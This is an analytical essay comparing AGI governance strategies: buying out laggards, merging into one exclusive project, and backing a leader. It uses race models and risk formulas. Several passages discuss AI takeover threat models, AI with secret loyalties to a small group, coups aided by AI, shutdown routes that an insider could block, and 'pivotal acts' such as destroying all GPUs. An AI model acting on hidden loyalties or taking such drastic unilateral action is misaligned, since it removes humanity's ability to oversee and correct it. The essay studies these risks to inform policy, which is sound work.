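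The example of the front-runner and laggard with independent risks shows why both might accept a deal in which the laggard leaves the race in exchange for technology. Suppose the prize is worth 100, ignoring computing costs and the further harm of a disaster. If both race, the front-runner has a two-thirds chance of winning, and there is a 76% chance that nobody causes a disaster, so the front-runner can expect about 51 and the laggard about 25. If the laggard leaves, the front-runner is certain to win and the chance of a safe outcome rises to 95%, so it can expect 95. The front-runner gains 44 and the laggard loses 25. Both would therefore be better off if the laggard received technology worth more than 25 to it and the front-runner lost less than 44 by providing it.

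For everyone else, the laggard's departure adds 19 percentage points of safety, whereas raising the laggard's safety to 90% would have added 9.5. As with the exclusive project, removing a developer increases safety more than making that developer safer, although under the best-shot rule the world would lose one of its attempts.

The condition about capability probably reflects what happens if the laggard breaks its promise. A front-runner two years ahead can give away six months of progress and still lead by eighteen months if the laggard starts racing again, but one only three months ahead would fall behind. The bargain is therefore least available in close races, where it would be most useful.

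Knowledge is also awkward to offer in exchange for stopping training, because the front-runner can't take it back. The front-runner could share it in stages, each after an inspection, or offer access to its finished AI systems, which it could cut off if the laggard resumed training. Inspectors would have to look for large training runs, and it would help them to have the data-centre reports that a safety floor might require.

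If there were several laggards, the front-runner would need a deal with each one, and the last to sign could demand the most because its departure would end the race. Generous terms might also lead new developers to start dangerous projects in order to be paid to stop, so governments would have to keep new projects from starting as well as persuade existing ones to leave.

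## Closing the other projects: what one exclusive project changes

A front-runner that pays its rivals to stop needs a separate deal with each of them. A government could close the rivals or merge them into the front-runner, and get an exclusive project in one step. In the United States, it might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the President control who receives scarce materials and make companies accept government contracts. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that the government could use the Act to take up so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, though it might need the agreement of Congress or the courts.

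SoylentNews reported in March 2026 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought AGI might be better as a government project but did not expect one on the current path. The Defense Department had recently threatened to use the Act against Anthropic.

### One link instead of several

Making one project exclusive mainly helps against weakest-link risk. In the five-developer example, even the poor exclusive project was safer under the weakest-link rule than the developers it replaced. Under the best-shot rule, closing projects only removes chances of success.

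A merger also reduces the variety of approaches people try. In the online discussion of Forethought's paper on a single Western project, one reader argued that nuclear fusion researchers in the 1960s were learning quickly from many small devices until supporters of one design, the tokamak, won most of the government money for about half a century, leaving other designs largely unexplored. Another reader replied that fusion had to wait for better magnets and electronics, so the difficulty of the problem may have caused the centralisation. The example is weak evidence about the speed of progress, but it shows how one funding decision can close many lines of research.

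Hastings-Woodhouse would give each approach to AI safety its own team inside the project. That would preserve some variety, although every team would depend on the same leaders for its computing power.

### Why rivals cut corners

Closing rival projects may also make the remaining project more careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. This is the winner-only rule, because the probability of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions.

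A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows its own capability or anyone else's, and all of them choose the same s. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε ÷ μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e to it. But the extra risk only matters if the team wins, which happens one time in n, so the expected cost is ε ÷ n. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the cost:

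s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n)

P(disaster) = 1 − μ ÷ (e × n)

If μ is at least e × n, teams choose total safety and the risk is zero. More teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win. Its own carelessness is therefore less likely to harm it, while the reward for reducing safety stays the same.

With μ and enmity (e) both at 1, five teams have an 80% risk of disaster, and merging them into two lowers it to 50%. The formula depends on e and the number of teams (n) only through their product, so five teams with an enmity of 0.4 would also have a 50% risk. Greater trust between developers could therefore, in principle, reduce the risk as much as a merger.

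The risk is higher when teams know more about capabilities:

| Teams (μ = 1, e = 1) | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two | 50% | 67% | 67% |

When everyone's capability is public, the leader knows how much care it can take without falling behind, and it chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, up to total safety. This gives inspectors a reason to be careful about what they publish, but not a reason to stop rivals from seeing one another's precautions, because the result concerns capabilities.

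Merging teams is not always safer, even in this model. When each team knows only its own capability, and e is 0.5 and μ is 5, the risk is 1.3% with five teams and 3% with two. Only teams with low capability take risks in that case, and the winner is less likely to be one of them when there are more teams.

In the model, a lone team has nobody to beat, so it would choose total safety and the risk would be zero. This understates the risk of an exclusive project, because the model assumes that any team willing to give up speed knows how to make its AI safe. With AGI, people worry that a team may not know how. The model supports the claim that rivalry adds danger, but it doesn't show how much danger would remain without rivalry.

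The model also fixes each team's safety effort for the whole race. A reader in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the model, objected that a laboratory might invest far more in safety once its leaders believed their current work could be catastrophic. If so, the model exaggerates the danger of having several teams. But leaders who see a rival close behind may find it hardest to slow down at that point.

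### A longer lead over China

In Forethought's analysis, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson ask what would change if the United States merged its AGI projects into one or closed all but the leading one. They use "Western" to mean roughly American, so China would still have its own developers.

They expect a single project to reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much, because regulation could restrain the companies without a merger. Competition can also reward safety, because it gives companies reasons to look for faults in their rivals' systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and sell products that customers trust.

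A critic in the discussion doubted that customers would apply much pressure, and later cited several companies that had released models that blatantly lied. Many people, including the critic, switched to these models because they were more capable. A Forethought author agreed that this was evidence against relying on customers, but did not expect an ordinary government project to do much better.

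Companies have since begun to restrain one another without merging. The Townhall opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories signed a letter asking the industry to "pace the frontier", and that the companies that signed the White House Accord agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest preparing thresholds for dangerous levels of automated AI research. If developers crossed one, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safer work. The Accord is voluntary and the thresholds are only proposed, so neither yet shows that regulation can slow a close race.

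The critic who doubted customer pressure also argued that rules strict enough to decide who may train which model, and when, amount to centralisation. Forethought uses the word only for a single project that does all the initial training. The distinction matters because several strictly regulated companies would still each control a powerful system.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling American computing power could speed up the project and give it a longer lead, which it could use to pause when its systems became dangerous. With an 18-month lead, for example, the project could pause for 15 months and still be ahead, which it couldn't do with a 12-month lead.

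Forethought describes several ways this could fail. China might centralise its own development in response, and do so more efficiently. A large American project could lose time to bureaucracy and produce fewer new ideas. China might also try to slow the project down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most of the best chips come from. If politicians had created the project to beat China, its leaders might find it harder to stop, however far ahead they were.

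Some critics would welcome the bureaucracy, because slower progress leaves more time for safety research. Forethought replies that a general loss of competence would slow safety work too. A delay helps only if the project gets more safety work done before its systems become dangerous.

### One perimeter to defend

Anyone who steals a model's weights turns one project into two, and the second may be the more dangerous.

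A critic of Forethought's paper compared a single large project, which a thief has a 50% chance of breaking into, with three projects that have similar models and separate security. If each of the three also has a 50% chance of being robbed, the chance that at least one loses its model is 87.5%. Even if the thief has to divide its effort and the chance falls to 33% each, the chance of at least one theft is still 70%. To match the single project's 50% risk, each of the three would have to hold its own risk to about 21%.

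But a project that holds the country's best AI is also a more valuable target. In the example, merging loses its whole advantage over keeping three separate projects if the thief's extra effort raises its chance of success from 50% to 70%. Forethought adds that attacks might also begin earlier, leaving the project less time to prepare its defences.

A single project may not be smaller than several companies combined, either. Three companies with 100 employees each have 300 people who could leak something, while a national project with 1,000 has more than three times as many. Forethought expects the US government could give strong protection to between two and five projects, which would reduce the benefit of having only one.

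They think that merging is more likely to stop thieves with fewer resources than to stop China. Merging would strengthen security, but China has the means to keep trying to steal models and would have more reason to. Keeping out smaller groups matters a good deal under the weakest-link rule, because a small group with a stolen model could be the least careful developer.

### Power without a rival to check it

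Competitors can expose faults that a developer would rather hide. They have the experts to recognise a dangerous shortcut and a commercial reason to publicise it. Forethought worries in particular about secret loyalties, hidden tendencies in an AI system to serve its developers or some small group. If such a system advised a government, its advice might favour that group in ways few outsiders could detect. With only one project, fewer independent people would know how to check for these loyalties.

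Customers would lose bargaining power as well. A company that withholds its best model may lose business to a rival that sells its own, but an exclusive project could withhold its best systems indefinitely. It would also be closer to the government, since a President has time to deal with only a limited number of projects. Forethought fears that these changes would make a coup easier, and that a coup backed by very advanced AI could lead to a permanent dictatorship.

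*AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay on the dangers of a single project, concedes that spreading development across projects may make high safety standards harder to coordinate. Forethought weighs both sides and concludes mainly that the effect of centralising is very unclear. Its best guess is that centralising would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power.

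That guess depends on how dangerous the companies are now. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, below 10%, so even a perfect merger could reduce it by less than ten percentage points. If a permanent dictatorship is about as bad as a catastrophe, a merger that made dictatorship ten points more likely would do more harm than good. For someone who puts the companies' combined risk at 75%, as in Gan's model, a merger could be justified even if it carried a much greater political danger.

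A high estimate of the risk can also lead to nearly the opposite of an exclusive project. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* expects the current race to end in human extinction or a tiny group with unprecedented power, but it recommends that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Governments could then see what every developer was doing and enforce limits.

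Such a plan needs extremely safe developers if their failures are independent. With 30 companies, each would have to keep its risk of causing a catastrophe to about 0.17% for the world to have a 95% chance of avoiding one. Shared research might make that possible, and it also lets everyone look for errors. But one government that hid a project could undo much of the benefit.

There are also options between one project and dozens. A Forethought author later wrote that two projects were probably better than one, and also better than six. Arithmetic gives this some support. Under the weakest-link rule, two projects that each carry a 5% risk would give about 90% safety, compared with 95% for one. Under the best-shot rule, two projects that each have a 50% chance of protecting everyone would raise the chance of protection from 50% to 75%. If dividing the resources made each project less likely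 to succeed, two would still protect better than one as long as each had more than a 29% chance. A second project could also check the first.

Forethought disputes the claim that centralisation is bound to happen, which some people give as a reason to plan one good project now. Rising training costs may reduce the number of projects, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to build, two developers can share the market and both make a profit. Governments could also work with several companies through defence contracts. To stop one company from gaining a permanent lead, they could require the leader to sell models to its rivals, trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one.

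### Which safeguards would survive

If a government creates one project, the project's internal rules have to take over some of what competitors used to do. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safeguards for that case, without taking a position on whether to centralise.

| Safeguard | What the project would do | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and dissent | Report dangerous capabilities at fixed times, after each large increase in computing power and whenever a listed ability appears; let a panel rule on staff objections | The American alert system for urgent intelligence; the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's panels |
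| Pauses | Let any staff member halt a training run, with more senior approval for longer pauses | The cord with which Toyota's workers stop a production line |
| Board | Give civilian technical experts the power to block larger models and new internal uses | The board that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons sites |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Have one team check the safeguards and another estimate the risk at each stage | Special inspectors general |
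| Crisis planning | Track foreign projects and prepare for theft, threats of war and an internal coup | The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment |
| Verification | Develop ways to check whether countries obey an AI treaty | Joint American and Soviet work on monitoring nuclear tests |
| Limits on automated research | Cap the authority of AI researchers and the speed-up they provide | None named |

Pauses may work better without a domestic rival. Anthropic's safety policy, as Hastings-Woodhouse describes it, allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less careful developer was overtaking it. A single project could set one threshold and keep to it. Staff would have to show the board why it was safe to go ahead before each major stage, from the start of training to the model's first use inside the project. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks nobody can yet make that case for very advanced systems,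 so a project that followed its rules would probably have to stop. A Chinese project close behind would bring back much of the pressure to continue.

The cap on automated research would benefit in the same way. If automated researchers made the work 30 times faster, people might need to spend at least 30 times as many hours reviewing it to keep up. A project without a rival could slow to the pace at which people can check the results.

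Reporting mostly depends on good procedures. In its first year, the intelligence alert system cut the time for urgent news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Dissent is more fragile, because an engineer who objects to a company's plans can now take a job with a competitor but would have nowhere else to do the same work after a merger. Outsiders would also find a secret claim harder to judge.

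The board and the auditors need people who understand frontier AI but don't work for the project. Hastings-Woodhouse would recruit them from independent safety organisations, but these have learned much of what they know by testing several companies' models, and would gradually lose their basis for comparison once the other projects closed. The nuclear precedent is also weaker than the proposal, because the Department of Energy must respond to its board's recommendations but doesn't have to accept them. Congress could give the AI board a veto, but leaders could ignore it if their AI had given them enough power to ignore Congress.

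An internal coup would be the hardest test. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the wider problem of concentrated power out of the report's scope, but says that a coup might call for an emergency shutdown or military intervention. The report also recommends disconnecting the project's data centres from outside networks. This protects the model from theft, but it prevents the President from switching it off remotely, so the order would have to go through one designated person inside the project. If that person had joined the coup, only physical force would be left, and if the President was part of it, even force might not be available.

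Verification is the most likely to survive, because much of it would happen outside the project. A national laboratory could run it with lower security clearances and foreign partners. The laboratory might develop chips that block forbidden training runs, which could limit the exclusive project as well as its rivals. Hastings-Woodhouse cites an estimate that convincing prototypes would take about 18 months of concentrated work.

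Forethought suggests a narrower project that would only do the initial training and safety testing. It would have to share models almost as good as its best with several companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. Some skilled outsiders would then still have access to the models and a reason to report faults. The project could still cut off their access, so the arrangement would be safer if another body controlled something the project needed, such as its supply of chips.

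### When the closures are worth it

An exclusive project has to be safer than the combined risk it replaces. Let R be the combined risk of the projects that a government closes or merges, and q the risk of the new one. Let h be the risk from everyone outside the ban, and h′ that risk after the merger. If these risks are independent, closing the others improves safety when

(1 − q) × (1 − h′) > (1 − R) × (1 − h)

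If the merger does not affect outsiders, h and h′ are equal and the condition is that q is less than R. Three companies with a 5% risk each have an R of about 14%, so a project with a q of 10% passes. If a foreign developer also has a 10% risk, and the merger does not change it, the chance of a safe outcome rises from 77% to 81%. But if the merger makes the foreign developer race harder and its risk rises above about 14%, a safe outcome becomes less likely than before the merger. At 20%, the chance is 72%.

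The ban on other projects must also hold. A government can close companies on its own territory, but its main leverage over foreign developers is the supply of chips, and an exclusive project gives other countries a stronger reason to build their own. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) describes this reaction after the American government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading AI model. The argument is that if national power depends on frontier AI, and the United States can withdraw it without considering its allies, any reasonable country would conclude that it needs its own. Leicht doubts parts of this argument and notes that middle-sized powers have failed for years to get close to the frontier. These countries may have the motive to break a ban long before they have the means, but China already has much more of both.

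The ban also becomes harder to enforce over time, because inspectors have to find ever smaller projects as algorithms improve. If it had a 5% chance of failing each year, it would have about a 40% chance of failing within ten years. It would have to last until people had either made advanced AI safe for anyone to build or found a way to protect everyone from developers who built it badly.

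## Backing the leader: how one success could protect everyone

A backed leader tries to protect the world from badly built AI without shutting down its rivals. For this to work, the leader has to build a lead, use it to work on safety, and end up with an AI it can trust. It then has to turn that AI into protection that reaches everyone before a less careful developer catches up.

The five-developer example gave the backed leader a 50% chance of protecting everyone. To reach that with four steps that all have to succeed, each step needs a chance of about 84%, because 0.84⁴ is about 0.5. If each step had a 70% chance, the leader's overall chance would be 24%, hardly better than the 20% it had without backing.

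A project that gets ahead and wrongly trusts its AI could cause the catastrophe itself, which may be worse than wasting money on a project that never gets ahead. The AI governance researcher Sammy Martin, who has compared several national strategies, warns that racing for a lead might produce misaligned AGI sooner or even provoke a world war.

### How far ahead the leaders are

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. On this index, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI also reports that the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026.

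Leads between American companies can be much shorter. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook OpenAI's o1 on the index at the end of March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 took the top place back 16 days later. The margins of error on these scores overlap, so even the order is uncertain.

A lead can also look different when measured in points rather than months. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that speed, the open-weight models' average gap of 8 points would take almost seven months to close, although their gap in months is four. The two measures probably differ because the frontier moves in jumps, so a developer can match a four-month-old model and still be far behind one that came out last week.

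Other measures put China closer. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that Stanford's annual AI Index puts the performance gap at 2.7%. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Companies tend to publish the benchmarks on which their models do well, so the independent measures deserve more weight.

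These comparisons cover only models that companies have announced or released. A company with a better model that it hasn't announced has a longer lead than the index shows, but anyone who stole a copy of that model could end the lead almost immediately.

### Spending the lead on a system it can trust

A lead of a few months may be too short to make an AI trustworthy, even if the leader spends all of it on safety. Martin favours trying to win a lead only if alignment is probably easy or moderately difficult and the project expects to win the race. He also describes how AI could speed up the work. Researchers might use a fairly simple supervision method to align one AI, have it automate harder research into how models work internally, and use the results to align the AI that does the protective work. The researchers would then only have to align the first AI themselves, but a mistake at that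 stage could corrupt everything that followed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that any project is on course to protect everyone in this way. In his essay *AGI Ruin*, he argues that an AI strong enough to protect the world is also strong enough to destroy it. Its developers would therefore have to get alignment right on the first critical attempt, with no chance to learn from a fatal mistake. He compares a weaker, safer AI to a sponge, which is perfectly safe but doesn't stop anyone else from destroying the world.

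He would accept a powerful AI that did the job with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thinks current methods cannot achieve even that. Anyone who agrees would expect backing the leader mainly to make the danger arrive sooner.

### Methods that rivals have to adopt

If the leader does obtain an AI that it can trust, the protection could take three forms, which differ in who has to cooperate.

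| Form of protection | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|
| Published safety method | Every developer that could cause a catastrophe |
| Spread defences, such as patched software, vaccines and detection of dangerous AI | The people and organisations at risk |
| Decisive defensive action | No other developer, though governments may resist |

Suppose the leader publishes a method that cuts the risk of any developer using it by nine-tenths. If all five developers in the earlier example adopt it, the world's chance of avoiding a catastrophe under the weakest-link rule rises from 39% to 92%. If only E refuses, the chance is 58%. The weakest-link problem returns because only one developer has to invent the method, but its full benefit depends on every developer using it.

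E also has the least reason to adopt the method if doing so slows development. A safety floor could require E to adopt it, so a backed leader and a floor may work better together than either alone. The leader finds out what works and, if it is willing to share the method, regulators make the careless developers use it.

### Defences that the targets have to adopt

A hospital that patches its software is safer whether or not a careless AI developer cooperates. Defences that are distributed widely therefore need cooperation mostly from people who want protection anyway. Martin's examples are very strong cyber-defence, vaccines developed quickly against biological weapons, and a way to find misaligned AI on the internet. All of them depend on defence being able to keep up with attack.

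People still buy too little protection, because some of the benefit goes to others. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, considers this a general weakness of markets and floats an "AI danger tax", similar to a carbon tax. He also discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's principle of speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Even if people eventually invent everything they can, it matters whether a vaccine or the pathogen it protects against comes first.

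Whether a defence arrives in time depends on three quantities. Let L be the leader's lead in months, and b the months it needs to make its AI trustworthy and build the defence. Let a be the share of still-unprotected targets that adopt the defence each month. The clock starts when the leader's AI becomes capable of both the attack and the defence, and a careless rival reaches that point L months later. If L is greater than b, the share of targets protected by then is

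coverage = 1 − (1 − a)^(L − b)

If L is no greater than b, coverage is zero. The table uses invented build times and adoption rates, but its four- and seven-month leads match Epoch AI's averages for open-weight and Chinese models.

| Lead | 3 months to build, 20% adopt each month | 3 months to build, 50% adopt each month | 6 months to build, 20% adopt each month | 6 months to build, 50% adopt each month |
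|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 months | 20% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 7 months | 59% | 94% | 20% | 50% |
| 12 months | 87% | 99.8% | 74% | 98% |

With a three-month lead, the defence is never ready in time. With a seven-month lead, a defence that takes three months to build and 20% monthly adoption, two more months of lead would raise coverage from 59% to 74%. Raising monthly adoption to 30% instead would bring it to 76%. A government backing the leader might therefore get as much from preparing hospitals and power companies to install updates quickly as from giving the leader more computing power. AI may shorten the build time, but it can do less to speed up adoption at a hospital that has to test every change before using it.

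The coverage needed depends on the threat. If the damage is proportional to the number of unprotected targets, 59% coverage prevents more than half of it. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, a perfectly effective vaccine can stop an outbreak by reaching about two-thirds of people. But if an attacker needs only one unprotected target to cause a catastrophe, even 99.8% coverage is not enough.

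The lead needed to reach a given coverage c is

L = b + ln(1 − c) ÷ ln(1 − a)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With three months to build and 20% adoption, two-thirds coverage requires a lead of about eight months, slightly more than the average American lead over China. Coverage of 99% requires almost two years. If half the remaining targets adopt the defence each month, the two figures fall to about five and ten months. The formula is optimistic in assuming that everyone adopts the defence eventually. It is also pessimistic in treating the rival's arrival as a deadline, since the rival's AI might not cause a catastrophe immediately.

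### Acting without the rivals' agreement

A decisive defensive action would work without waiting for others to adopt it. A leader with a seven-month lead that took six months to build a defence would finish one month before rivals caught up. If the defence instead depended on adoption, and 20% of its targets adopted it each month, it would have reached only a fifth of them by then.

The idea comes mostly from Yudkowsky, whose usual term is "pivotal act". Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. It compares AI development to dealing cards until an ace appears, where a red ace is a good superintelligence and a black ace is a disastrous one. A card that raised the chance of the ace being red from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, while one that raised it from 50% to 51% would be very welcome but not pivotal.

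Arbital's definition covers more than decisive defensive actions. It also includes using AI to run simulated human researchers at thousands of times normal speed, although the researchers would still have to solve alignment themselves.

In the MIRI essay, Yudkowsky expects that two years after the first developer gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too. Even if the largest developers all agreed to hold back, better algorithms and cheaper hardware would eventually give weaker developers the same power. A careful leader must therefore use its AI to stop the others, and may have only six months to three years to do it.

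His example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this and uses it only to show how powerful the AI would have to be. He also argues that no safer substitute exists. A safer act would have to be weak enough for a harmless AI to carry out, strong enough to stop every other developer, and impossible for people to do now without AI.

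In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which considers dangerous technologies in general, Bostrom argues that a cautious first inventor does little good if a rush of incautious ones follows before the world has become stable. He thinks general protection would require two capacities that the world lacks. The first is the ability of states to stop almost any individual or small group from preparing an act of mass destruction. The second is a reliable way to make states cooperate when the stakes are highest. In theory, one dominant superpower could provide the second by imposing a solution in an emergency.

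Yudkowsky's argument concerns what the leading developer would do with its AI, while Bostrom's concerns permanent powers, probably held by states. Permanence matters because others could undo the effects of a single action. In the online discussion of a critique by AI researcher Andrew Critch, one reader pointed out that governments would treat a team that destroyed their chips as an enemy and then build new ones, so the team would have to hold off every army and, in effect, govern the world. Another reader replied that an action that allowed people to rebuild would not count as pivotal, and that an AI might persuade governments instead of fighting them. Even so, the action would have to keep working long after the initial surprise.

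### What the plan does to the race

Critch (2022) argues in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* that planning a decisive defensive action can cause harm even if nobody carries it out. The project would need staff who were willing to attack other companies, which would make those companies reluctant to cooperate with it. Staff might come to distrust colleagues who had doubts. Rivals who learned of the plan would fear for their safety and try to beat the project, and its staff would feel pressure to act before someone stopped them.

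*Claim*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, models the effect on racing. Two equally capable developers each decide whether to race, and the first to build a safe AI immediately controls all other AI development. A catastrophe is worth −1 to both, and holding back together is worth 0. The post's author did not check its results carefully, but a small case is easy to work out by hand. Suppose racing has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, winning safely is worth 0.5, and seeing the rival win safely is worth −0.5.

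| Payoff to one developer | The rival races | The rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Race | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Hold back | −0.6 | 0 |

If the winner can control the loser, racing is better whatever the rival does. Both developers therefore race and end up worse off than if they had held back, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose the winner can't control the loser, so that winning is worth only 0.2 and the rival's success is worth 0.1. Racing alone is then worth −0.04, and a developer that trusts its rival to hold back will hold back too, so the problem is one of trust.

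Critch also rejects the assumption that the leader has to do everything itself. Before it has AGI, the leader could show outsiders what its systems can do and help governments regulate them. One reader answered that governments had seen frightening demonstrations of gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, and had not banned it. The reader expected AI to be even harder to regulate, because its dangers are less obvious and its profits are much larger.

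The same reader thought that one project acting alone was far more likely to succeed than an agreement among the major governments, even after allowing for hostile reactions. Critch replied that such comparisons leave out the fear and panic the plan would cause before anyone acted. Neither had data, and who is right probably depends on how close the rivals are. A project years ahead could provoke them and still finish first, but leads of four to seven months leave little margin if rivals speed up.

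### Who should hold the power to intervene

Critch thinks that humanity should be able to shut down AI hardware in an emergency, but that AI companies should not be the ones planning to do it. In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he suggests that many states and companies could each build part of the protection. They might make the internet much more secure and set up a network that could shut down equipment running rogue AI. The change would come in pieces, so no single project would alarm everyone else.

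Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would control the network, how it would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. These are weakest-link questions, because a network covering every country but one would miss a dangerous AI in that country unless its members were prepared to use force.

Other readers disagreed about whether to discuss a single act at all. One objection to Critch's follow-up was that extra steps can make a careful project less likely to cause a disaster itself, but more likely to finish too late to prevent someone else's. Another reader put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at only 2–5%, and preferred many small changes that together shift what developers do. A comment on *"Pivotal acts" means something specific* warned that the term encourages heroic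 plans, and that people mostly make complex systems safer in other ways.

Giving the power to states has its own dangers. Bostrom imagines a system in which everyone wears a device that streams video and sound for AI to analyse. At about $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1% of the world's income. Some threats could leave only hours or days to react, so governments would have to build the system in advance, and a later government could use it to oppress people. Bostrom acknowledges this risk of "turnkey totalitarianism" but doesn't say whether the benefits outweigh it.

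*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* tentatively opposes worldwide surveillance because such surveillance could make a totalitarian government permanent. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance.

Bostrom suggests designing such a system to work only with the permission of several independent parties. The same safeguard would help with what he calls the unilateralist's curse. When several actors can each take a drastic step alone, one mistaken judgement is enough for it to happen. If five careful developers judged independently and each had a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to intervene, the chance that at least one did so would be 41%. Requiring at least three of the five to agree would reduce the chance of a wrong intervention to about 0.9%.

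The same rule would also block some interventions the world needed. Suppose each of the five had a 60% chance of recognising a real emergency. At least one would recognise it 99% of the time, but three or more would do so only 68% of the time.

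## Which rule AI risk appears to follow

Readers of Forethought's paper on a single Western project debated on LessWrong, an online forum, whether one bad AI would be enough to ruin everything or one good AI could save everyone. Aaron Scher, the critic who doubted that customers would push companies towards safety, took the first view. He borrowed Bostrom's image of invention as drawing balls from an urn. In his version, each AGI project draws one AI from an urn where some AIs do what people intend and others don't, and a single bad one could cause a catastrophe. More projects mean more draws and so a greater chance of drawing a bad AI, even if nobody is racing.

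The argument depends on attack being easier than defence. If one group tried to destroy humanity and another with similar resources tried to protect it, Scher expects humanity would be destroyed. People are easy to kill, and an attacker might gain control just by threatening a few of them or their families. Terrorists often succeed, and assassins have killed 8% of American presidents. Scher also thinks biotechnology and autonomous weapons favour the attacker. A good AI built three months before a bad one would therefore not help much.

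One of the paper's authors replied that one responsible developer could save the rest by finding a way to align very capable AI and sharing it, by running experiments that prove ordinary training produces AI that seeks power, or by showing that a company can take proper precautions and still make money. Scher put the chance that each would meaningfully change the risk, if it happened, at about 75% for sharing an alignment method, 30% for the experiments and 20% for showing that a careful company can make money.

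His doubts were mostly about what other people would do next. A company that shares a solution gives valuable knowledge to its competitors, and he had seen little sharing of safety research that was useful in products. Proof of a danger helps only if it leads somebody to stop. He guessed that if the leading developers all held back voluntarily, open-weight developers and others might take one to three years to reach the same level. That looks generous given that Epoch AI put the average gap for open-weight models at four months in 2026, although those developers might slow down if the leaders gave them nothing new to copy.

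The author thought a good developer would matter far more than a bad one for the next few years, but that this could reverse once AI could design world-ending weapons. The two views therefore differ partly on timing. If the author is right, governments have some years in which a best-shot rule roughly applies, but they would need a working safety floor before those years end.

### How good the defence has to be

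One formula can cover both views. Suppose that n projects each build one AI, which is bad with probability p and good otherwise. If all of them are bad, a catastrophe follows. If at least one is good, it helps to defend the world, but each bad AI still has a chance f of getting past the defence. With all these chances independent,

P(safe) = (1 − p × f)ⁿ − (p × (1 − f))ⁿ

The second term removes the cases in which there is no defence because every AI is bad. The formula becomes the weakest-link formula when f is 100% and the best-shot formula when f is zero. The table uses an invented p of 10%.

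| Chance that a bad AI gets past the defence (f) | One project | Two projects | Five projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (best-shot) | 90.0% | 99.0% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 90.0% | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| 25% | 90.0% | 94.5% | 88.1% |
| 50% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 77.4% |
| 100% (weakest-link) | 90.0% | 81.0% | 59.0% |

For any p between 0 and 100%, a second project makes the world safer only if f is below 50%. Scher is therefore right about the second project as long as attack wins more often than not. The row for 25% also fits a Forethought author's later opinion that two projects are probably better than either one or six, since six would give 86%.

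The author who replied to Scher expected better odds from five projects, two of which had solved alignment, than from one project with a 40% chance of solving it. To match the single project's 40% chance of safety, the two good AIs would have to stop each of the three bad ones about 74% of the time. The required rate would be lower if they first persuaded some of the other developers to adopt their solution.

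We can't determine f from Scher's examples. The assassination figure is per president, not per attempt, so it doesn't give the chance that an attack succeeds. Protecting one person is also a different problem from protecting a civilisation. Scher himself accepts that killing everyone with current technology would be hard.

He also compares attackers and defenders with similar resources, which they may not have. He guesses that attackers have an advantage of clearly more than 1 to 1 but less than 1,000 to 1. If defenders needed ten times an attacker's resources, the good AIs of several large companies could hold off a small developer or a criminal gang but not a rival of their own size, so only large developers would be weak links. At 1,000 to 1, almost any developer would be a weak link.

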